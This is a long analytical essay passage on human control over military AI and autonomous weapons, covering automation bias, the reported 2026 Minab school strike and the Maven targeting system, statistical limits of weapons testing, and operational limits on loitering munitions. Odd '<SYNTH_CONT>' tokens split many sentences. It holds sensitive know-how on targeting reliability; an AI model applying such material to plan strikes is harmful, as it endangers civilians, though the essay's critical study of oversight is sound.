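*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the principle as necessary but insufficient. Kimball proposes regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would increase the value of waiting, the alternative in the formula. A leader who can wait an hour without losing the ability to respond has time to check a warning and less reason to act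 on one that nobody understands.

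## How the form of human control changes the required level

An explanation of a warning can help a president who has an hour to check it, but probably not one who has five minutes. Similarly, what the crew of a loitering munition need to know about the weapon, and how far they have to trust it, depends on when they can step in and what they can still change at that point.

### Sharkey's five levels

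Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted their scale from Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which ranks weapons by how people and software share the task of choosing a target.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
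| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

The verdict on level 3 is surprising because many people would regard human approval of every attack as firm control. Sharkey bases it on psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, which stress or hurry easily disrupts. Fast thinking settles on a single interpretation and does not look for missing evidence. Someone thinking this way may mistake rakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or take a man firing a rifle for a fighter when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

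Software that presents one target for a person to approve or reject encourages fast thinking. Sharkey sees some of the same danger at level 2, where people in a hurry may simply choose the top target on a ranked list.

Sharkey bases his verdicts on how people think and takes little account of what the weapon is for. He would reject the warship's gun because it works at level 4, although the alternative is to let the missile hit the ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons seems more sensible. But even if an army has good reason to use level 3 or 4, Sharkey's argument is still a reason not to expect much from the person at the console. The army has to require more of the machine when that person can contribute less.

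### What each kind of controller needs

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, divides control over an autonomous system into two parts. Operators need to be able to predict how the system will behave where they use it, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does. An army that gives up one of these abilities has to compensate with the other.

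A person who approves each attack keeps most of the power to correct the system's mistakes, because the system waits for approval. The analyst using the targeting software needs to understand each suggestion, including which image it comes from, how old the image is and what else the object might be, but does not need to predict the next one. Fairly erratic software could be tolerable if its mistakes were easy to see.

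The sailor who supervises the ship's gun can learn its typical mistakes before the mission, but must also recognise one as it develops. Scharre calls the stakes "damage potential", which depends on how hazardous the task is and how much time passes between a failure and its correction. Suppose a battery fires every 10 seconds and begins to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. If its supervisor needs 30 seconds to realise this and another 10 to stop it, the battery will have fired at friendly aircraft about four times. A supervisor who saw the problem coming could have prevented all four shots. A supervisor therefore needs early operational predictability, at least of failures.

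A crew that only sets limits before launch cannot correct a weapon afterwards. Scharre compares this with a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns how it behaved only on coming home. At worst, a faulty weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software may fail in the same way at the same time. If a crew launches 20 munitions, a shared flaw can produce 20 wrong strikes. The crew therefore need predictability of effects, which here means being able to judge before launch how much harm all 20 could do inside the boundary if every one went wrong. An enemy who jams the radio link can, without warning, leave a weapon's supervisor equally unable to intervene.

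The account in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) fits this last case well. In this account, knowledge of the weapon, knowledge of the surroundings and control over where and when the weapon operates together allow people to predict what will happen. A crew that knows little about the recogniser could partly compensate by choosing an emptier place.

Some military researchers expect most human control to take the form of limits set beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the term "meaningful human control" assumes low machine autonomy and encourages micromanagement, and they prefer "command". In what Western armies call mission command, a leader states the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to proceed. The Geneva negotiators have also changed their wording,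 to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The comparison with subordinates is useful, but mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, which are missing with a machine. A lieutenant who finds a bus on the road knows why the commander would not want it hit, even if nobody mentioned buses in the orders. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Until machines can do better, a commander who delegates decisions to a machine in this way needs to know the effects in advance with more certainty than a commander who delegates them to a lieutenant.

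### How many errors get past the person

Supporters of a weapon that nobody can explain often reply that a person will check its output. Simple arithmetic shows how much that reply is worth. Let e be the share of the system's suggestions that are wrong, and d the share of those errors that the person catches. The share of suggestions that are wrong and still get through is

e × (1 − d)

Suppose the software is wrong 5 times in 100. A person who catches 80 per cent of its errors lets 1 through, and a person who catches 20 per cent lets 4 through. If automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, reduces the share of errors caught from 80 to 20 per cent, four times as many errors remain even though the software is just as accurate.

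The same formula gives the level an army must require of the software. If the army can accept r wrong attacks per suggestion, e must be no more than r / (1 − d).

| Share of errors the person catches (d) | Errors the software may make per 100 suggestions, if only 1 may get through |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 |

Software that is right 95 times in 100 would be enough with an alert checker, but with a complacent one it has to be right almost 99 times in 100. A reviewer who assumes that human approval makes up for weak software is assuming a value for d, and should have to say where that value comes from.

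Improving the software can even let more errors through, if users who now rarely see a mistake stop looking closely. Suppose engineers cut its error rate to 2 in 100. If d, the share of errors that users catch, then falls from 0.8 to 0.2, 1.6 errors per 100 get through, up from 1 before the improvement.

The formula leaves out the good suggestions that a suspicious person rejects, so someone who refused everything would have a perfect d but be useless. It also treats d as fixed, although d depends heavily on what else the person can see. An analyst with the drone footage can notice that the "rocket launcher" is a well-drilling truck without understanding the software, while an analyst with only a marker on a map and a score of 0.93 can catch almost nothing. Human control can therefore make up for an opaque system only if the person has a separate way to check it.

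### Automation bias in tests and in combat

Sharkey bases his rejection of level 3 partly on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, published in 2006. Participants used an interface to supervise Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and assign them to targets. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. This result is directly relevant to d, but it covers only the cases in which the computer was wrong. If the computer were nearly always right, the same people might make fewer mistakes overall with it than without it. The experiment is stronger evidence for distrusting the human check than for banning level 3.

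Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested who is most prone to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice labelled as coming from a person or from AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a command post. But the pattern is still a problem for any army that plans to give its soldiers only two days of training on new software.

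The best-known combat cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey presents them as examples of what happens when people have only a short time to veto a machine's decision.

The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado the following year. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's own identification signal was apparently not working, so nothing contradicted the classification. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft had the crew waited, because its flight path was changing.

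The crew seems to have approved the shot rather than failed to veto it, but in either case they lacked the same knowledge. A minute was hardly enough time to take in a fuller account of how the software had reached its answer. It would have helped them far more to learn months earlier that a friendly aircraft coming down to land can look like an incoming missile, and that they could test the classification by waiting a few seconds.

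### Do explanations help people to catch errors?

Explanations should in principle raise d, since a person who sees the AI's reasons can spot a bad one. The experimental evidence, most of it civilian, is discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with the help of AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

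In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. People gained from working with the AI when they were better than it on their own, presumably because they knew when to overrule it.

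Explanations may still help a trained analyst, because an average over 106 experiments can mask the effect of good explanations, and few of the participants were professionals who had worked with one system for years. But an army cannot count an explanation as a safeguard merely because the software offers one. It has to measure whether its own operators catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

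Explanations also tend to get worse when conditions change, which is when people need them most. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), drawing on experience at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that even for a fairly narrow job such as recognising objects, explainability depends on the model, its training data and the setting, and often degrades when new data differ from the old. If the loitering munition's recogniser makes more mistakes in the snow, which raises e in the formula, the highlighted patches meant to justify its choices may become less trustworthy at the same time, which would lower d.

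### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest account of how the school became a target is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

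Part of the story is well supported. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) noted that the school also had its own website. But the American targeting database still listed the building as a military facility. According to the officials, one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

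A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the attack indiscriminate. It said American forces knew of a substantial risk that they were hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which goes beyond negligence. It also said they had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site without properly verifying it. The Pentagon had not announced the results of its own inquiry by early December, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), an Iranian agency's summary of a Newsweek analysis.

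AI's role is disputed. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. The Los Angeles Times reported that the school's entry went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take staff hours took minutes. The officials said that some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

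Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that in October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News that the Bloomberg report was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, though he advised waiting for the final investigation. Military Times had reported in March that former military officials also blamed people, who had supplied Maven with out-of-date information.

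Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale has suggested that Iran may have disguised sites to look like targets, according to Mother Jones' *Palantir’s co-founder thinks we should be less judgmental about that deadly Iran* (2026). He offered no evidence in those remarks, and the suggestion fits badly with the painted walls and the website. The UN mission considered the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no sign of military use.

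Nobody has shown that AI chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting describes a human process that used AI, and the head of Central Command has said that people kept final authority over what to attack. Military Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, but no public evidence shows what it did, if anything, in this case.

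"Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" overlap more than Palantir's denial suggests. If the officials are right, the people who trusted Maven to notice old data made a human error by misunderstanding the software's limits. That is a failure of understandability even if the software worked as designed. Two people who know Palantir's Pentagon contracts told the reporters that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often form a different idea of what such tools do. The contracts do not correct that idea for analysts who have never read them.

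The case also shows that the number of people in the process is a poor measure of control. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in such an attack. If three of them each caught half of all errors independently, only one error in eight would survive. But if all three consult the same database and the database is wrong, none of them will catch the error. A legal justification that software drafts from the same entry wouldn't reveal the error either, however well written.

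An independent review might have helped. The Pentagon had teams whose work included mapping the civilians around a target, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut their staff by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from 10 people to 1, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The reporters could not establish whether a review would have exposed the mistake, but it would at least have made someone look at the site itself instead of its entry in the system.

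### When there is no time to explain

Wood objects that a crew in combat may have only seconds to read an explanation. This holds for a sailor with a missile on the way, but it is much less convincing for the school building at Minab, which had been in the same place for years. The urgency there came from an order for an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Whoever set that pace could have chosen to take the fixed targets more slowly.

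Palantir's Sankar said that AI makes safety checks more consistent, and that work that used to occupy 50 people for two weeks now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of human work to 4. Much of the lost time was surely drudgery, but during some of it a person might have looked at a picture and noticed a football pitch.

Training and interface design can explain a system to operators at a time when they can use the explanation. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR study that draws on lessons from the car industry, argues that an interface gives real control only if operators can easily do what they need to with it and have trained enough to use it well. They have to learn when to trust the system and when not to. Such training would have helped the Patriot crew, and Wood's dog handlers rely on it too.

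Puscas cautions that although dashboards that reveal part of an AI system's reasoning can reduce mistrust, they also complicate the interface and so can weaken the control they are supposed to support. Studying a heat map, for example, takes a supervisor's attention away from the sky. It would be better to show less information and choose it well. For a target list, the most useful item may be the date someone last confirmed what the building is, which an analyst can read in a second. The system could also hold back any target whose confirmation is more than, say, a year old until a person has looked at a fresh image.

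After Minab, Palantir added AI that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Los Angeles Times quoted a person familiar with the work as saying that the AI has already caught some anomalies. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

An automatic check of this kind is worth having, particularly if it draws on sources outside the targeting database. But people may rely on it as some apparently relied on Maven. If software errs 5 times in 100 and a person catches 80 per cent of the errors, 1 gets through. Adding an automatic checker that removes half the errors before the person sees them cuts that to 0.5, provided the person stays alert. If the person relaxes and catches only half of the remaining errors, 1.25 get through, more than without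 the checker.

Training carries a similar risk. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction could leave operators more trusting than no introduction at all. Puscas adds that a system that keeps learning needs new kinds of training, because operators' understanding of it becomes outdated. An army can test whether either problem affects its own crews by putting deliberate mistakes into exercises, such as a school still labelled as a military site, and counting how many the crews catch. The result would be an estimate of d for those people, that software and that pace of work. If the crews catch few, the army can slow the work down, change the display or demand better software, but it should stop citing the crews' approval as a safeguard.

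## What testing can show, and how the environment changes it

A crew that catches all 30 planted mistakes in an exercise could still miss almost one in ten in the long run. Weapons tests have the same problem. A minimum level of predictability, whether fixed or graded, is useful only if testers can tell whether a weapon meets it, and when failures are rare, that takes far more trials than most people would guess.

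### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a loitering munition gets through n trials without a mistake. If p is its true failure rate and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^n

Testers want to know the highest p that is still believable after the clean run. By the usual convention, they rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the result is

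p ≈ 3 / n

According to the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 clean trials, they can say the rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so testers need over 50 per cent more trials to show the same rate.

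The table applies this to the illustrative thresholds for different missions.

| Mission | Required chance of proper behaviour | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting an armoured vehicle on a road with some civilian traffic | 0.90 | 30 | 47 |
| The same hunt beside a crowded bus station | 0.99 | 300 | 470 |
| The same hunt where a mistake would do ten times as much harm again | 0.999 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
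| A decision to launch nuclear weapons | 0.99999 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The munition identified vehicles correctly in 95 of 100 trials, and on the ordinary road the crew could accept 10 failures in 100. These trials leave no margin for error, because a weapon with a true failure rate of about 10 in 100 could also fail only 5 times in 100 trials by chance.

Good weapons can also fail a demanding test. If an army requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a munition with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as the limit allows, yet it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Its makers will be tempted to adjust something small and run the trials again. Retesting is dangerous if the weapon is no better than the limit, because such a weapon has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one campaign of 3,000 trials but about an even chance of passing at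 least one of 14. Reviewers therefore need to see every campaign, including the abandoned ones.

Flight testing alone can't practically show that an aircraft meets the aviation targets. To show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion flight hours without one, or more than 300 years of non-stop flight by 1,000 aircraft. They rely on analysis of the parts instead. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This analysis is much less useful for a machine-learned recogniser, whose mistakes don't come from parts wearing out, and adding a second copy doesn't help when both misread the same image.

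Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties, and note that better simulators have made this more practical. They think the possible consequences of a failure in combat justify the delay for testing. Simulated sorties cost little, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the battlefield. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, think simulated data is often inadequate when the risks are especially high, and want tests in real settings followed by gradual deployment.

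Real trials can also mislead if they are not independent. If a munition makes 3,000 passes over the same 30 scenes, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

After every software update, testers have to decide whether the earlier trials still count. Davidovic and Regan want rules, agreed beforehand, on which changes require which tests, so that a new map display does not force engineers to retest the target recogniser. A weapon that keeps learning in use is a harder case because each new version may effectively be a new weapon. If engineers released a new recogniser every month and had to show that each one's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, testers would have to complete 100 trials a day without a failure.

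### When the surroundings change

All these figures hold only for conditions like those of the trials. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how even a carefully developed weapon can do worse elsewhere. Suppose its makers train it on pictures from many climates but field-test it only in temperate parts of Europe, adjusting it after each mistake. After many rounds they have tuned it to those test sites, and it may underperform in the tropics even though its training data included tropical pictures. Because the weapon's software is partly opaque, nobody may notice the problem until the weapon is in use.

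Simmons-Edler and colleagues give no figure for the size of the drop. To measure it, an outsider would need both test and combat results for the same weapon, and armies have little reason to publish either. The mechanism is well established, but outsiders usually have to take the size of the drop for any particular weapon on trust.

An average can conceal a large drop in performance. Suppose the munition picks the wrong vehicle in 5 of 100 searches in clear weather and in 40 of 100 in fog. If 2 per cent of the trials took place in fog, the overall error rate is 5.7 per cent, close to the clear-weather figure. A crew that relies on that figure in fog underestimates the error rate by a factor of seven. The test report should give the results for each kind of weather and the number of trials behind each, because the fog result might rest on only a handful.

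Clutter causes similar problems. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, in Popular Science, reports that in October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company showed a video of a targeting algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

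Civilian traffic can make a weapon far more dangerous even if its recogniser stays equally accurate. Suppose the recogniser flags 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. On open steppe it might meet ten armoured vehicles and one civilian lorry, so almost everything it flags is a proper target. Near a town it might meet 100 civilian vehicles for each armoured one, and roughly two in three of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. A tester who measured only the recogniser's two rates would not detect this difference.

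Accuracy figures from trials therefore mean little without a description of the traffic in those trials. For the same reason, a supplier and a critic can quote different figures for the same weapon and both be correct.

The environment also includes other automated systems. Davidovic and Regan note that one algorithm often feeds another, so testing one alone may not reveal how the whole chain behaves. Twenty systems on the same battlefield make 190 possible pairs, before counting larger groups, and an army cannot test its systems with the enemy's. Adding a backup system does not always help. Spazian and colleagues warn that it can make the whole more complex, or weaken supervision by encouraging automation bias.

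Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, day and night, and three densities of traffic give 120 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, that is 360,000 trials for one version of one weapon. Understanding how the weapon works can greatly reduce that number. If engineers know that a seeker responds only to heat, they can ignore the colour of the vehicles and concentrate on snow, sun and warm engines. If nobody knows what a recogniser responds to, testers have no sound reason to leave out any combination. An opaque system therefore needs more testing than a transparent one to reach the same confidence. This is a stronger argument for explainability than most arguments about what operators can read on a screen.

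Even with good engineering knowledge, testers can deliver at most what Davidovic and Regan call an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which they expect the system to perform as intended. This is more useful to a commander than a single score, but someone has to decide what counts as a new environment. A recogniser might work well in one region and badly in the next for reasons nobody anticipated. Operators may also find it hard to tell that a weapon has left its envelope, because some changes, such as a different local make of lorry, are harder to notice than a sudden snowfall.

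### Failures that are certain but impossible to describe

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel traces the problem to data. An autonomous system acts on what its sensors collect, and it can perform as it did in testing only if those data are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used. In war, sensor data meet these conditions only some of the time, because smoke hides half a vehicle, dust covers a lens, or a crew welds a metal cage onto its tank. In a press statement that UNIDIR (2021) issued with the study, he said that all complex weapons fail but that autonomous ones fail in ways that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

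Even a low failure rate makes a wrong target likely when an army launches enough munitions. If a munition picks the wrong target in 5 of 100 searches, an army that launches 100 of them has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one wrong pick. At 1 failure in 1,000, an army that launches 1,000 still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A crew cannot predict whether its own launch will fail, but a general who orders 1,000 launches can foresee that at least one probably will.

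Similarly, an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn next year but not which ones. It can estimate the number because it has decades of records from the same towns. An army that takes a munition somewhere new does not know even the failure rate, and it may not know how the munition will fail.

Soldiers can plan around a weakness that testing has revealed. Popular Science gives two examples. If trials show that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in trials, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over.

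One system's failure can also cause harm through another system. Holland Michel gave the magazine the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as having very few civilians. Soldiers acting on the rating would not know it was faulty and might not have time to check it, so they could then harm civilians with a second weapon that worked perfectly.

Ordinary weapons also fail unforeseeably, and Davidovic and Regan acknowledge that testers can try any weapon in only a fraction of the places where it may be used. A faulty shell, however, usually lands near its aim point or does not explode, and gunners know this pattern well enough to keep a safe distance. When a recogniser fails, the munition may make a precise hit on a bus 10 kilometres from the nearest tank. Holland Michel is therefore right that the range of failures is wider, though they differ from a heat-seeking missile's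 mistakes more in degree than in kind.

Spazian and colleagues think it may not be possible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical fault that they could not specifically have anticipated, even though they knew that some fault would occur. The difficulty seems smaller if responsibility depends on the worst harm that any single mistake could do in a given place. A commander can foresee that harm without knowing which mistake a munition will make, and can be at fault for choosing a place where a mistake could hit a full bus. Davidovic and Regan make a related point about design when they suggest accepting some risk of failure and concentrating on weapons that fail without causing harm.

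### Limiting the use instead of improving the system

If testers cannot show that a munition is predictable enough for its task, its users can still restrict the task. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, treat this as the main way to deal with unpredictability. They say that complete predictability is technically impossible, and that even simple rule-based weapons are hard to predict because the result depends on what is there when they strike.

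They describe three kinds of control. Users can restrict the weapon itself, for example by target type, area or duration; restrict the surroundings by keeping civilians out; or supervise the weapon and step in. In 2020 they found that, for every autonomous weapon in service, armies already had a person determine where, when and for how long it could operate and what it could attack. The table shows how restrictions on the weapon would affect the loitering munition.

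| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles only | Intended strikes on buildings, cars or people on foot | A tractor may resemble an armoured vehicle |
| A marked area | Strikes anywhere else | A civilian vehicle may be inside the area |
| A time limit | Strikes after conditions have had hours to change | Conditions may change within minutes |
| One munition at a time | Repetition of the same mistake before anyone notices | The first mistake |
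| A small warhead | Most harm to people further away | Harm to whoever is in the vehicle |
| A fail-safe that ends the mission | Continued flight after a detected fault | The munition may not detect the fault |

Limits on area and time reinforce each other. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the search area evenly, at a rate of r for each square kilometre and hour. If the munition searches an area A for a time T, the expected number it meets is

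N = r × A × T

With r at 3, an area of 8 square kilometres and a two-hour flight, the munition meets 48 civilian vehicles on average. If the crew halve both the area and the time, it meets 12. If the recogniser wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 50, the expected number of wrong flags falls from about 1 to about 0.24.

The crew can draw a smaller box in a minute. Engineers could achieve the same reduction by improving the recogniser until it wrongly flagged only one civilian vehicle in 200. To demonstrate that error rate, they would need to test it on about 600 sightings of civilian vehicles without a mistake, in conditions like the town's.

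The reduction to a quarter assumes that civilian vehicles arrive evenly. If two are already parked in each square kilometre, a shorter flight doesn't remove them, and the total falls from 64 to 20, which is 31 per cent of the original. If all the traffic drives in from outside, the number depends more on the length of the boundary than on the area. Halving a square's area shortens its boundary by only about 30 per cent, so halving both area and time leaves about 35 per cent of the traffic. A quarter is still a good rough guide, and the reduction is large in all these cases.

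A harder problem is that the munition may also find fewer tanks. If the tanks are spread as evenly as the civilian traffic, a smaller search box reduces both by the same proportion, and the balance between military gain and civilian harm does not improve. To improve it, the crew need to know the town well enough to exclude a larger share of the civilians than of the tanks, perhaps by leaving out the half of the area that contains the main road or by flying during a curfew.

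A smaller box and a shorter flight help even when the balance stays the same. Scouts can watch four square kilometres more closely than eight, and what they reported at noon is more likely to still be true at one o'clock than at two. Boulanin and colleagues put great weight on this, because the user's judgement at activation has to remain valid until the last strike.

Limits are also only as reliable as whatever enforces them. The experimental interceptors over the empty sea stop after ten minutes because they run out of fuel, so that limit does not need 3,000 trials. A boundary in the munition's software needs its own trials because it depends on the munition locating itself correctly, and an enemy can interfere with that. Any rule that a weapon should stop when uncertain also needs trials. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the 2012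 version of the American directive as requiring a weapon to request more human input or end the attack if it cannot complete the attack as its operators intended. This works when the system can detect its own uncertainty, but the recogniser that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle may not register any.

Boulanin and colleagues think restrictions on the weapon are not enough in most combat. A target profile limited to warships or incoming missiles may be reliable, but no sensor on the munition can detect when a bridge has stopped being a military objective. They therefore want a person to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings. In some places users can instead control the surroundings, by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or in the air or by putting up barriers and warnings on land, though this is much harder in a town.

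Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that gives a rough estimate of how many people supervision requires. It calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. By this formula, a single munition with one payload needs three people, and 20 such munitions need 41. An army that buys munitions to save personnel is unlikely to provide that many, so it will be tempted to rely on limits alone.

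Limits on where a system may operate can substitute for predictability better in some places than in others. They reduce the need to know how the software will behave, but increase the need to know what is in the area. Over the empty sea, the navy knows what is there and hardly needs to understand its interceptors. In a town, the crew know neither what is in the area nor how the software will behave, and shrinking the area only reduces the number of people at risk. Article 36 lists limits and understanding as separate duties, and the town is the strongest case for keeping them separate.

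### Why understandability is harder to score

Testers can measure predictability by counting failures under specified conditions. Understandability has no equally obvious measure, because different people need to understand different things. Davidovic and Regan point out that testers need to diagnose faults, forecast behaviour and find the limits of dependable performance, while an operator needs to judge how far to rely on a particular output at the time. A system that records its internal processing in detail might be very useful to the tester and useless to the operator, and a single average score would hide that difference.

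Asking operators whether they understand the system is not a reliable substitute, because they can be confident but wrong, like an operator reassured by the husky heat map.

Browne and Bailey propose a broader assessment. Many military programmes use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has proved itself in operation. They argue that an AI system could reach level 7, a working prototype in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five criteria:

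- alignment, or whether the system's behaviour fits its commanders' goals and the rules of engagement
- justified confidence, or whether test evidence supports trusting it
- governance, or whether the organisation can oversee and update it
- data readiness, or whether its data suit the mission
- human readiness, or whether its users know what it can and cannot do

A system would have to meet a minimum standard in each of the five categories, so excellent accuracy could not make up for untrained operators. This structure is sensible, but the standards are qualitative, and Browne and Bailey admit that deciding whether a system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. They quote an American national commission on AI, which found that government agencies "lack common metrics to assess trustworthiness that AI systems will perform as intended". An assessor can use the five categories to decide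 what to examine, but they do not supply those metrics.

A more measurable approach would be to test whether operators can predict what the system will do. Examiners could show a crew 40 recorded scenes, 30 in which the munition chose correctly and 10 in which it failed, and ask what it did in each. A crew that always answered "it chose correctly" would score 75 per cent, so the useful figure is how many of the 10 failures the crew predicted. According to Boulanin and colleagues, John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory wants operators to learn how the weapon interacts with the place where they will use it, when to trust it and when to look harder, and what its unusual cases are. The scenes could be chosen to cover these points.

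Such an exam would have the same statistical limits as tests of the weapon. A crew that foresaw all 10 failures might still miss about one in four in the long run, so the examiners would need many more scenes to be sure. The exam would also measure only what users need before or during a mission, not what an investigator needs afterwards.

The examiners could include only known failures, so a perfect score would not prepare a crew for the clustered radiators. They could narrow that gap by running the recogniser in the background on ordinary surveillance flights, where it could not fire but would log what it would have attacked. Davidovic and Regan recommend this kind of "shadow testing". If the flights passed 100 vehicles a day, the log would cover 3,000 in a month, all from the place where the army meant to use the weapon. Analysts would still have to work out what each vehicle was, and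 they could add every mistake they found to the next exam.

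## How the type of adversary changes the required level

An enemy can change both how predictable a system is in use and how predictable it has to be. The size of the change depends on what the enemy knows about the system and is able to do. Soldiers who know a munition is searching for them have a reason to mislead it, unlike the drivers it records in a shadow test on an ordinary road.

### Four kinds of adversary

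Some military AI systems face no adversary, at least for a time. Software that plans supply convoys between bases in peacetime performs about as it did in testing, provided the roads and loads are similar. The required level of predictability and understandability then depends only on the consequences of a wrong plan.

An enemy that does not adapt affects a system much as a difficult environment does. Mines laid years ago can still kill, but nobody moves them in response to the robot searching for them. A column of vehicles may be harder to recognise than those in the trials because its crews have always hung nets over them. In such cases the attained level drops once, and testers can measure the drop with a result that stays valid. The required level hardly changes, except that it falls if the enemy shoots, because waiting becomes more dangerous.

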